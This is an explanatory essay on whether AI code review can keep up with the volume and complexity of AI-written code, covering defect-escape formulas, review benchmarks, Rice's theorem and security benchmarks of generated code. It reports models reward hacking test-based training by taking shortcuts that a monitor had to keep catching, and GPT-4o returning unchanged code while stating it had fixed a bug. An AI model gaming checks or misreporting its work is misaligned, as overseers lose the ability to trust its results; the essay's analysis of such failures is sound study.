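# Whether AI's ability to check code keeps pace with the code AI writes

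## The question and the quantities that decide it

Code review is the examination of a proposed edit to a program by someone other than its author, usually before the edit becomes part of the program. For decades people both wrote and reviewed code, but AI systems now do a good part of each. A coding agent writes and edits code over many steps, using tools such as a file search or a test runner. A review agent reads a proposed edit and reports the flaws it finds. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company for 28 months. By the end of that period, about nine in ten proposed edits carried an AI label.

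People disagree about whether checking can improve as fast as AI-written code grows in volume and complexity. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe two camps in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One sees human review as the bottleneck, and the firm StrongDM even instructs its agents that people must not review code. The other wants a person to be accountable for every change. Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, both require human review of each one. Removing human review is safe only if machines can check code well enough on their own, while requiring it is practical only if people can read code about as fast as machines write it.

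Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimated that autonomous agents raised commits (saved edits) by 180% but releases by only 30%. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) summarises the study and interprets the gap as a sign that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to review, testing and release. The figures fit that interpretation but don't prove it, since demand for new releases may also have grown more slowly than the supply of edits.

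### How a change reaches users

A code base is all of a project's code. A change, which GitHub calls a pull request or PR, is a proposed set of edits to the code base, and the diff is the set of lines that the change adds, removes or alters. The usual process at Google, according to its published account, begins when an author writes the edits in a private workspace and uploads them with a description. Automated tools may comment before the author sends the change to one or more reviewers. The reviewers open the diff and attach comments, and the author revises and replies until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". The author may commit the change to the shared code base only after that, a step that most other places call merging.

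Throughout this process, tests also check the new code. A test is a small program that feeds the code a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. After merging, the change goes out to users in a release. Users report failures, and developers repair them with further changes, which pass through the same stages and can introduce new mistakes. Google does not expect review to be perfect because it is one layer of defence alongside tests and static analysis (tools that examine code without running it). Google also values review more for keeping code understandable than for catching errors, so counting errors measures only part of what a firm loses when it does less review.

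### A bug, and what it takes to find one

Suppose an online shop wants to show customers their past orders ten at a time. A coding agent proposes a change in the language Python, with this diff, where a plus sign marks an added line:

```
+ def order_page(orders, page, size):
+     # pages count from 1
+     start = page * size
+     return orders[start:start + size]
```

Python counts list items from 0, so page 1 should begin at item 0, but the third line makes it begin at item 10. A customer who opens the first page sees the eleventh to twentieth orders, and a customer with seven orders sees nothing. The correct line is `start = (page - 1) * size`. This flaw is a defect, or bug, because it makes the program behave wrongly. A test could catch it, but an author who misunderstood the page numbering may repeat the mistake in the test. If the test requests page 0, it receives the first ten orders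 and passes.

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to break security. The faulty page only annoys customers, but if the code that fetches the orders took the customer's number from the web address without checking who had logged in, anyone could type a different number and read a stranger's orders. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction. One of its definitions of *weakness* covers any defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behaviour, while its *vulnerability* entry requires a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger.

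Recall is the share of the defects present that a checker finds. Precision is the share of the checker's reports that are real defects. If a change contains four defects and a review agent leaves five comments, two of which name real defects, its recall is 2/4, or 50%, and its precision is 2/5, or 40%. An agent can raise its recall by reporting every suspicion, but this tends to lower its precision. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that reads the diff once with one prompted to go back and look for missed bugs. Pushing the agent to find more bugs also produced more noise. The paper calculates precision by dividing hits on the known bug by all comments, so a valid comment about another flaw lowers the agent's score. It reports a separate "usefulness rate" that gives credit for such comments.

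Recall is harder to measure because it requires a count of all defects, including those that nobody has found. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017) substitutes the 769 defects that tools, reviews and tests together found in its case study. That total omits any defect that all three missed, which makes every technique's recall look higher than it is. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, uses customer reports instead. If developers found 90 defects before release and customers report 10 in the next 90 days, the developers removed 90%. The percentage depends on how long customer reports are counted, and Jones notes that an industry group that stops after 30 days gets higher figures. Benchmarks for review agents avoid the problem by collecting code changes with a bug that someone later confirmed, but they ignore any other bug in the same change.

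### Four senses of complexity

The average AI-written change may also become harder to check. A change can be complex in at least four ways, which *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured separately on 1,000 changes from 98 public projects.

- The size of a change is the number of lines it touches. The shop's change has four; the median in their collection was 189.
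- A change can mix several kinds of file, such as program code, tests and build settings, and a reviewer then has to keep several sets of conventions in mind.
- A bug may be visible in the diff or only through distant code. The comment "pages count from 1" gives the shop's bug away. Had the agent left it out, and had the numbering rule stood only in the file that draws the web page, the same lines would look correct to anyone who read the diff alone.
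- The code base as a whole may be small or vast. The public projects averaged about 3,000 source files, and two company code bases that Yang and colleagues also examined averaged more than 100,000.

A review agent was less likely to find a bug when the change was larger or more mixed, or when the bug was not visible in the diff. The size of the code base had no measurable effect after controlling for the size of the diff. Code base size may still matter indirectly, because a smaller share of the bugs in the company code bases was visible in the diff. Even if AI is making software more complex, it is therefore hard to predict how well AI can check code without knowing which of these four factors is increasing.

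### Counting the defects that escape

An escaped defect is one still present after review and repair. A short formula ties the quantities together:

**Escaped defects = V × d × (1 − c × r × f)**

V is the number of changes that enter the code base in some period, and d is the average number of defects in a change when it reaches review, after the author's own tests. Review coverage, c, is the share of changes that a person or machine reviews. Recall is r, and f is the share of found defects that someone repairs correctly. Of the V × d defects that arrive, review and repair remove the fraction c × r × f, and the rest reach users. A repair that removes one defect and creates another leaves the total unchanged, so it isn't counted as correct in f. Jones calls these repairs "bad fixes" and, in one of his worked cases, assumes that they make up 7% of repairs.

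Models of this kind are older than AI coding. *A COQUALMO-based Case Study and Derived Decision Support Scheme*, by Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, explains and applies one called COQUALMO. COQUALMO starts with the number of defects introduced, multiplies it by one minus the fraction that automated analysis removes, and then does the same for peer review and testing. This assumes that each technique catches its usual share of whatever the others have left. Two reviewers who each independently find half the bugs together find three quarters, but they find only half if both overlook the same bugs. So it matters whether the model that wrote the code also reviews it (same-model review) or a different model does (cross-model review).

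Suppose 1,000 changes contain an average of 0.2 defects each, with coverage of 0.9, recall of 0.5 and correct repair of 0.9. Of the 200 defects, 180 are in changes that get a review, reviewers find 90, repairs remove 81, and 119 escape. The numbers are illustrative, but the recall is realistic. Jones gives an average of 50% for informal peer review, with a range from 35% to 60%, and 85% for formal inspections. The table shows what happens when AI doubles the volume of changes while coverage and repair stay the same.

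| Case | V | r | Defects arriving | Defects escaping | Share escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.50 | 200 | 119 | 60% |
| Volume doubles, recall unchanged | 2,000 | 0.50 | 400 | 238 | 60% |
| Volume doubles, recall improves by half | 2,000 | 0.75 | 400 | 157 | 39% |
| Volume doubles, count held | 2,000 | about 0.87 | 400 | 119 | 30% |
| Volume doubles, perfect recall | 2,000 | 1.00 | 400 | 76 | 19% |

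Even if the reviewer caught every defect in the changes it reviewed, 76 defects would get through, because a tenth of the changes get no review and a tenth of the repairs fail. If those two rates stay the same, no gain in recall can hold the count at 119 once volume has grown slightly more than 3.1-fold. Total PR volume grew nearly that much at the company that He and colleagues studied, reaching 3.1 times its early-2025 level.

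Larger changes tighten the limit. The median change at the same company grew from 35 to 61 lines. If defects rose in proportion to lines, which is a crude assumption, d would rise from 0.2 to about 0.35. Two thousand changes would then contain about 700 defects, and about 130 would escape even with perfect recall. In that case, better review agents alone could not keep escaped defects from rising. Coverage or repair would also have to improve, or the code would have to contain fewer defects.

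The formula uses averages, so it ignores which changes go unreviewed and how severe each defect is. Teams do not skip review at random. If the 100 unreviewed changes in the starting case were harmless documentation fixes, all 200 defects would be in reviewed code and 110 would escape. If the unreviewed changes had twice the usual number of defects, 128 would escape. The formula also counts a misaligned button and a leaked password as one defect each. In the 2017 case study, automated tools found 585 of the 769 defects, but reviews and tests were far more efficient at finding the most severe ones.

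### Two meanings of keeping pace

Checking can keep pace by holding constant either the number of defects that escape or the share that escape. If volume doubles and nothing else changes, the share stays constant, but the number of escaped defects rises from 119 to 238. Keeping the number constant is much harder, because the escaping share must shrink by the same factor by which incoming defects grow. Checking can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. If volume doubles and recall rises to 0.75, the escaping share falls from 60% to 39%, but the number of escaped defects rises by about a third.

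Real records show the same split. He and colleagues estimated that reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, rose 1.4-fold per developer while all changes rose 1.8-fold. Reverts became more numerous but made up a smaller share of changes. The right standard depends on who bears the harm. A customer who gets twice as many features may put up with twice as many small faults. For vulnerabilities, the count is the better guide because an attacker needs only one usable flaw.

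### Which evidence bears on which factor

No single kind of study yields all five quantities.

| Kind of evidence | Factor it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | limits on r | actual rates |
| Tests of code that models write to order | d | whether set tasks resemble daily work |
| Studies of real repositories | d | which code AI really wrote |
| Review benchmarks | r, and precision | c and f, and bugs that nobody has confirmed |
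| Self-review experiments | r when the writer is also the checker | how much other checkers would add |
| Company records | V, c and the size of changes | most of the defects that escaped |
| Searches of existing software for vulnerabilities | r, for security flaws | how many flaws the search missed |
| Repair tests | f | whether a repair that passes the tests is correct |
| Machine-checked proofs | d, for the properties proved | errors in the specification |

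A specification states precisely what a program must do. A machine-checked proof shows that the program meets its specification, and another program verifies each step of the proof. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of defect, but only defects that violate the specification. If the shop's specification had said that pages count from 0, the faulty function would have satisfied it.

Precision isn't in the formula, but it affects two of its factors. Pereira and colleagues warn that developers can tire of a tool and abandon it if too few of its comments are useful. Developers who stop reading the comments fix fewer of the defects the agent found, which lowers f, and a team that switches the agent off lowers c. Yang and colleagues score an agent on its five most important findings, as a rough allowance for how much a person will read.

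Coverage needs the most care, because it is easy to count but not very informative by itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a change as reviewed only if a human other than the author gave it a formal review. He and colleagues track human and automated review separately, and found that human review fell from 89% to 68% of changes as automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Both count an approval without a single comment as human review. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), a study of the browser Chrome and the programming toolkit Qt, found that review measures were only indirectly related to defects after release. Earlier research cited by Yang and colleagues did link greater participation in review to fewer such defects, so the connection is stronger in some projects than in others.

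Escaped defects are the hardest quantity to observe. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of reverts declined slightly as automated review took over, which they take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also note that the measure misses defects that nobody reverts, and that growing volume dilutes it.

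## Theoretical reasons for and against checking keeping pace

Nobody can build a checker, with or without AI, that finds every bug in every program and never raises a false alarm. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour concerns what a program does when it runs, regardless of how its code is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Examples are "returns the right page of orders" and "never shows a customer someone else's data".

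### What Rice's theorem rules out

The proof shows that a perfect checker could also tell whether any given program ever finishes running, which Alan Turing had already proved no algorithm can do for every program. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program returns the right page of orders. To find out whether some other program, A, ever finishes, a programmer could write a new program that runs A and then returns the right page of orders. The new program returns that page only if A finishes, so the tool's verdict on it would also reveal whether A finishes. If an algorithm could do this for every program, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

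The theorem applies to tools that must be right about *every* program. A real checker has to miss some bugs, flag some correct code or give up on some programs, but it could still find 99% of the bugs in the code that companies write. The theorem also held before AI wrote any code, and it is no stricter when there is more code to check, so it gives no reason to expect checking to fall further behind.

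Developers can also write programs that are easier to check. A function that goes through a finite list once always finishes, and a tool can confirm this from the text alone. Many programming languages reject any program that might add a number to a name, although this rules out some harmless programs too. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) cites a study of 1,100 Android applications in which 22% of the non-trivial methods (functions inside a program) had at least one property that an algorithm can decide. One such property is a low bar, since a method has many properties that matter. Spring favours deliberately limited languages for the parts of a program that read outside input, because programmers can prove more about code that can do less. Such languages are not widely used, but that might change if coding agents take over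 the extra work of writing in them.

### Interactions can outgrow the code

Two components can each be correct and still fail together. If an online shop's web page counts from 0 and its order function counts from 1, neither file contains an obvious mistake, but customers see the wrong orders. A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so growing from 10 components to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, a 110-fold increase. Some bugs need three components to appear, and the number of possible groups of three grows from 120 to 161,700. A firm that uses AI to build a system ten times as large may therefore need more than ten times as much checking.

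Modular design limits this growth. Suppose a team sorts the 100 components into ten modules of ten, and each module interacts with the others only through one interface, a fixed list of the requests it accepts. The modules then have 45 internal pairs each, or 450 in all, and the ten interfaces form another 45. The total of 495 is a tenth of the original number. Some verification methods also prove that a change to one part of a program's memory cannot affect the rest. A tool can then recheck only the part that changed, so the amount of checking depends more on the size of the change than on the size of the system.

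These savings last only as long as everyone respects the interfaces. A coding agent that bypasses an interface to finish a task creates an interaction between two parts of the code that no reviewer expects. An interface must also state everything that other code relies on, including whether page numbers start at 0 or 1. Modular design may be one reason code base size had no measurable effect of its own on the review agents that Yang and colleagues tested. But it probably contains only part of the problem, because many bugs in the company code bases they used were not visible in the diff.

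### Finding a bug and showing that there are none

People often assume that checking is easier than producing, as with a sudoku that may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. For code, this holds when the claim is that a bug exists. Anyone can confirm the bug in the shop's function in a moment by giving it seven orders, asking for page 1 and getting an empty page, even if finding the bug took a week. Machine-checked proofs are also much easier to verify than to find.

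Showing that code has no bugs is much harder than showing that it has one, because the code must be right for every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 585 years. A proof can cover all of them at once, but only if someone has written a specification of what the code should do. Without one, "no bugs" has no definite meaning. For example, whether a request for page 0 of a shop's orders should return the first ten orders or an error depends on what the shop wants.

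A failed search for flaws does not show how many remain either. Fuzzing is a technique that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, and Spring asks what to conclude if 300 hours of it find nothing. Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. Spring argues that this method fails for estimating flaws through fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the two samples are not independent.

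A review agent can attach a failing test to each report, and a machine can discard the reports whose tests do not fail. This raises precision with little human effort. Recall is harder to raise because no similar check shows that the agent has reported every problem. Tests also cannot confirm every kind of report. No finite run proves that a program will never finish, and no test shows that code will be hard for the next developer to understand.

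### Whether search can drain a code base

Even without proof that no bugs remain, developers can try to find them all. If a code base never changes, each correct repair leaves one bug fewer, so a good enough search should eventually find the last one. How long that takes depends on how many bugs there are. Security experts debated that number in 2014, when the US government was deciding whether to keep the vulnerabilities it found for spying or report them for repair.

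Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each repair removes a real share of the openings available to attackers. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so repairing those the Americans find barely hinders anyone else. Schneier thought they were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. The Heartbleed vulnerability went unnoticed for two years, then two researchers independently discovered it within two days. Tools that remove whole classes of easy vulnerabilities can therefore improve security a great deal, even if many hard ones remain.

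The security specialist Dan Geer took the more optimistic side that August in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014), a keynote speech at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. He said that removing one vulnerability is a real improvement if there are six, but undetectable if there are six thousand. Geer believed vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the world's supply, by offering ten times any competing bid, and publish them all. But colleagues had seen web applications so large that only machines could have written them, flaws included. He thought this might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction.

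Spring takes the opposite view and concludes that there will always be another vulnerability to find. He calculates that a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory, a modest amount for a phone, has so many possible states that writing out their number would take more than eight billion digits. But one mistake can cause many faulty states. The shop's single wrong line produces a wrong page for every customer, and one edit corrects them all. Spring counts equivalent faulty states as one vulnerability, so his figure shows that nobody can check every state, but not that the number of separate flaws is large. His better argument rests on defining a vulnerability as a violation of a security policy. Under that definition, unchanged code can gain vulnerabilities when its surroundings or its owner's rules change. For example, a server that answers requests from anyone may be working as intended on a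 public network but be vulnerable on a private one.

AI has revived the optimistic side. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.) Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called such defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The defects are probably finite, but the number found does not show how many remain. Mozilla's earlier scan with a weaker Anthropic model had led to only 22 fixes. The scans may have differed in scope, but the gap suggests that the earlier one missed many vulnerabilities. A still stronger model might find many that Mythos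 missed.

Software in use also keeps changing, and new code brings new bugs. Suppose a code base has 1,000 vulnerabilities, and each month developers find and repair a fifth of those present. If nobody adds code, about 69 remain after a year. If new code adds 50 a month, the total never falls below 250, because at that level a fifth of the stock is exactly 50. In general:

**Long-run stock = vulnerabilities added per month ÷ share removed per month**

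If AI doubles the number of vulnerabilities added from 50 to 100 a month, the stock settles at 500. To bring it back to 250, developers would have to remove 40% a month instead of 20%. Better search lowers the stock but cannot eliminate it while new vulnerabilities keep arriving. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that developers remove the same share every month. If they find the easy vulnerabilities first, as Schneier's argument implies, the share will fall over time. On the other hand, the same tools can check new code before release, which reduces the number added. Theory alone therefore cannot answer Geer's question about machine-written code, because the answer depends on whether AI speeds up the arrival of flaws more than their removal.

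### Whether a checker can capture what people want

So far, the argument has assumed that someone can say what a program should do. The team behind Alibaba's Qwen models doubts this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). They argue that checking a solution is usually easier than producing one, but that this is now reversing for coding agents, which can easily generate complex solutions but have made reliable verification the harder problem.

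One argument against checking keeping pace is that people often cannot state all their expectations until they see one violated, so a test suite, a checklist or an AI judge can only approximate what they want. If developers then train a model to score well on the approximation, the model learns to exploit the places where the score and the intention differ, which researchers call reward hacking. A good checker would need to be practical to use at scale, faithful to what people want, and hard for a model to exploit. On this view, most existing methods meet only two of these requirements. Tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what people want. AI judges are practical at scale and more faithful, but stronger models can fool them. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to exploit, but there are too few of them.

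The team demonstrated the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. The tasks were software repairs, and success meant passing the tests. In one set of attempts, about 60% passed overall, but the 4% in which the model retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time. The team then trained one model with a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised suspicious shortcuts, and another without it. On average across three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed with a detected shortcut in 28.6% of attempts and without one in 40.2%. For the model trained with the monitor, the figures were 0.6% and 60.5%. The 60.5% figure is only as reliable as the monitor, since a shortcut that the monitor misses counts as an honest pass. The team also had to keep updating the monitor during training because the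 model could find new shortcuts.

Another experiment gives more reason for optimism. AI evaluators judged up to four complete programs for each of 104 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the program that scored best on the task's tests 70.4% of the time, compared with 67.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 62.6% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At least within the Qwen family, the newer model was the better checker. Some evaluators also made mistakes a human might make, such as grading code without running it or fixing a program's bugs before grading it.

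These results support the claim that models can exploit a fixed check. They do not establish that checking has become harder than writing, because the team never compares the effort or success rate of the two on the same tasks. The team also judges the evaluators with a test suite, which by the team's own argument captures only part of what people want. The evidence comes from training, where a model makes a vast number of attempts at the same reward. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, similarly concludes that verification often limits progress more than raw capability does, but it too draws on work about training. The Qwen team's remedy is to keep rebuilding the checks as models improve. That work would never end, but checking could still keep pace if developers kept doing it.

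### Why repeating the check is not enough

A milder version of the same pressure arises in ordinary development when a coding agent revises its work until an AI reviewer approves it. Some AI safety researchers argue that such loops cannot make code trustworthy by themselves, because they remove only the errors that the reviewer can detect. Suppose a program has 100 defects, the reviewer can detect 70 of them, and each round removes half of the detectable defects that remain. After one round 65 defects are left, and after five rounds about 32, but the total never falls below 30. Using a different model as reviewer helps only if it can detect some of those 30.

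The best reply is that real loops include information from outside. A customer who sees an empty page will complain, which exposes a bug the reviewer would never have noticed. This may be good enough for much commercial software. It works badly where the first failure is very damaging or where nobody would notice a failure. For example, a scoring error in the code for an AI safety experiment can make a safety method look better than it is without crashing the program or causing any user to complain. Researchers who hoped for a good result also have little reason to look for the error. Those who make this argument conclude that people must keep reading and understanding the most important code, at least until someone shows that an automatic check can reliably tell whether code does what its authors intended.

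## Defects in code that models write under test

The most direct way to estimate d, the number of defects in a change when it reaches review, is to give a model programming tasks and count the flaws in its answers. Researchers have run such experiments since 2021, mostly to look for vulnerabilities, because a tool or a simulated attack can test for a known type of security flaw. Most of these experiments report the share of answers with at least one flaw, so they estimate d only roughly.

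Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. They wrote 89 scenarios in which a careless programmer could easily introduce a well-known weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable. But a programmer can reject or correct a suggestion, and two experiments with human participants had different results on how much that helps.

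*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023), students programmed a shopping list in C, and the assisted group introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above that of the unassisted group. The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference between the two results. Perry and colleagues set problems in which security was the main difficulty, such as encrypting a text, whereas the shopping list was an ordinary program that needed careful memory handling.

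### Working code has improved faster than secure code

Later benchmarks check both whether a program works and whether it is secure. In *BaxBench* (2025), a model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and handles the data. The benchmark runs ordinary tests on the backend and then attacks it. Even for the best model, 62% of the programs were wrong or vulnerable. Across models, on average, about half of the working programs had a security flaw.

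Newer results look better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a run of the benchmark's 28 scenarios in one Python framework, without any reminder about security. Of the 28 programs, 26 worked, and 17 of those (61% of the 28) also withstood every attack, compared with 38% for the best model in the original results. The comparison is loose because the new run was small and used only one framework. The 17 may also be too high, because the security tests failed to finish for five programs. Even so, attacks succeeded against nine of the 26 working programs, so security is still well behind correctness.

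Any such count also depends on how thoroughly testers attack the code. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used AI to generate new attacks for the same 28 scenarios, and these succeeded against more than twice as many programs as the human-written attacks did. A manual audit of all 71 new attacks found only one that was unsound. The new attacks left out an explicit check for passwords stored as plain text, though, which the human authors had included. Each set misses flaws that the other finds, so counting successful attacks gives only a minimum number of insecure programs.

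*SecRepoBench* (2025) tests models on real projects, where they must fill in missing code that passes both functional and security tests. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites it and *AutoBaxBuilder* as evidence that newer models write fewer vulnerabilities, although a significant number remain.

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, reports almost no progress. Its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes a test with 80 tasks in four programming languages. Each task is a function with a gap and a comment that describes the missing code, which can always be written in a safe or an unsafe way. For example, a function that looks up a customer is unsafe if it pastes the customer's typed text straight into a database command, because an attacker can then type commands of their own. Passing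 the text separately prevents this attack, known as SQL injection. Veracode's own static analysis tool then looks for the unsafe version.

In Veracode's first round of tests, in July 2025, more than 100 models chose the unsafe version in 45% of tasks. A year later, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the figure at 44%. Models with more parameters did only slightly better, with a pass rate of 53% compared with 51% for small models. The share of answers that compile rose from about 50% in 2023 to 95%, according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

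Some models did improve, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini reached 72% in October 2025, when most models from other companies scored between 50% and 59%. The best model in the 2026 report, GPT-5.5, scored 68%, so the top score did not rise. The four-point difference is about three tasks on an 80-task test, which is too small to show a decline. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 56%, against 51% for the others, and Veracode suggests that the reasoning works like an internal code review.

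The average is flat, but models avoid some types of flaw far more often than others. In the 2026 report, they avoided SQL injection 83% of the time and weak cryptography 87% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which text from one user runs as code in another user's browser, only 15% of the time, and log injection, in which an attacker's text forges entries in a program's records, only 12% of the time. A model that always avoided the first two flaws and never avoided the other two would score 50%. The average could therefore stay near 55% for years even if models learned to always avoid the flaws they already handle well.

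Veracode acknowledges that a model may be unable to tell which data comes from an untrusted user, because it sees only one function. A careful programmer might clean the data anyway. In a real project, though, a model could look up where the data comes from or rely on a web framework that already cleans it, so the failure rate on these two flaws may overstate the danger.

The security vendor Endor Labs has tested agents that can explore a whole project. On its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5 produced working code for 84.9% of tasks in April 2026, but code that was also secure for only 24.0%. OpenAI's tool Codex, using the same model, scored 62.6% and 22.4%, so changing the software around the model changed the functional score by 22 points and the security score by less than two. To count as secure, an answer must pass hidden tests that came with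 the original repair of a vulnerability. Endor Labs excludes tasks whose hidden tests demand details that nobody could reasonably guess, and removes answers that an agent copied from the known repair.

A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 prompts that invite common security weaknesses and ran two static analysis tools on the Python code they wrote. The tools found nothing to report in 34.8% of first drafts by Sonnet 5, compared with 46.9% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 54.4% for Opus 4.8. The study used few prompts and did not try to exploit the flaws, so this ranking could change on other tasks.

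In all of these tests, models have become better at writing working code than at writing secure code. Security has improved in some of the tests but not in others. The tests that run real attacks deserve more weight, because a successful attack proves that a flaw exists, whereas a static analysis tool can flag harmless code. Those tests suggest that security has improved, but more slowly than correctness.

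### Why these failure rates are not defect rates

Veracode's 44% is not a suitable value for d in the formula for escaped defects, because the company chose tasks that have a tempting unsafe answer, and most changes to real software involve no such choice. If one change in ten involved one, and models chose the unsafe answer 44% of the time, these flaws would add about 0.04 defects to the average change. An analysis of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, which Surikov cites, found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python.

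Other features of the tests lower the estimate. Veracode looks for four types of flaw, so it passes an answer that contains a fifth type or an ordinary bug like the shop's wrong page number. It checks that the code compiles but not that it works correctly. The results are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on d.

The tests also leave out what happens between writing and release. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) tested what it calls raw models, with no additional tools, guardrails or human reviewers. Its prompts did not mention security, on the reasonable ground that programmers often don't realise a task has security implications. A firm that adds one sentence about security to every prompt may do better. Sun and colleagues found that a general instruction to follow security best practices substantially improved the backend programs written by all three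 agents they tested.

Most of these benchmarks also don't give the same tasks to people. A 44% failure rate shows that models write many vulnerabilities on tasks where they are likely, but not that replacing human authors with models would raise d. The tests are better suited to comparing results on the same tasks when one thing changes, such as the model, the prompt or the surrounding code.

### Larger files and silent failures

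Yang and colleagues found that review agents miss more bugs in larger changes. If defects also become more common as code grows, d rises as recall falls.

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested models on 212 real commits from eight open-source C projects. Most were bug fixes, with a median of four changed lines, compared with 15 for new features. The researchers gave each model the file as it stood before the commit and the developer's description of the change, and asked it to write the change in one attempt. They then compiled the result, scanned it with a static analysis tool and ran the project's tests where it had any. Finally, two doctoral students compared each patch with the human version.

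The best model, GPT-4o, wrote a correct patch for 69 of the 212 commits. Yet 124 of the 143 patches that could be tested passed their project's tests. The gap was widest in FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video toolkit. All 56 of the GPT-4o patches that reached FFmpeg's tests passed, but the students judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 wrong patches passed every test.

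These failures are silent because repairs often come without a new test for the bug. If the model leaves the bug in place and breaks nothing else, the old tests still pass. In some cases GPT-4o returned the code unchanged but stated that it had fixed the problem. A reviewer who trusts the passing tests and the model's summary would approve such a patch.

Success also varied with the size of the file and function. For GPT-4o, files averaged 1,317 lines when the patch was correct and 4,972 when it was wrong, while functions averaged 50 and 106 lines. Success rates were also lower for very small files, perhaps because they gave the model too little information.

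File size may not be the only reason GPT-4o did worst on FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. These two projects have the largest files, but they are also highly specialised. Comparing files within FFmpeg roughly controls for that specialisation. GPT-4o succeeded on 6 of 37 commits in the smaller files and 4 of 38 in the larger ones. This fits the claim that GPT-4o does worse on larger files, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

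The success rates are out of date. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other two models, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder, were small enough to run on a laptop. None of the three could compile its code and try again, as coding agents do, so many of the compilation errors would probably disappear today. The silent failures are more likely to persist because they result from missing tests.

Current agents still struggle when they have to keep extending a program. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page lists results for a benchmark that measures how code quality degrades as agents add to a code base, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. The leading runs of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed the core tests at 66% to 74% of checkpoints but met the benchmark's strict standard at only 14% to 16%.

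### How flaws in existing code spread to new code

Agents read the code around their task and imitate it, which helps new code fit in. Pearce and colleagues had already noticed that adding secure or vulnerable example functions to the prompt changed the security of Copilot's completions. Sun and colleagues tested whether coding agents, which choose what to read, also copy the flaws they find. They kept the task identical and changed only the security of the existing code.

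In the first experiment, an agent had to write a new backend in a folder that already held up to five finished ones. The new program didn't depend on its neighbours, and the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers prepared two working versions of each neighbour, one secure and one insecure, and also ran the task with no neighbours. Each agent attempted each of the 96 tasks three times.

With insecure neighbours, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the agent. That is 6 to 13 programs out of 288, and chance could explain a drop of this size in any one agent. However, all three agents (GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) did worse with insecure neighbours than with none, and better with secure ones. The average difference between secure and insecure neighbours was 7.8 points.

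The second experiment was more realistic and had much larger effects. The researchers started with 1,507 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, all involving unsafe use of memory. After checking about 50 by hand, they selected 20 in which the repair touched a single function and similar code existed elsewhere in the project. For each, they deleted the code around the old vulnerability and asked the agent to fill the gap from a description that didn't mention the danger. They used two versions of each project, one with safe similar code and one with unsafe similar code.

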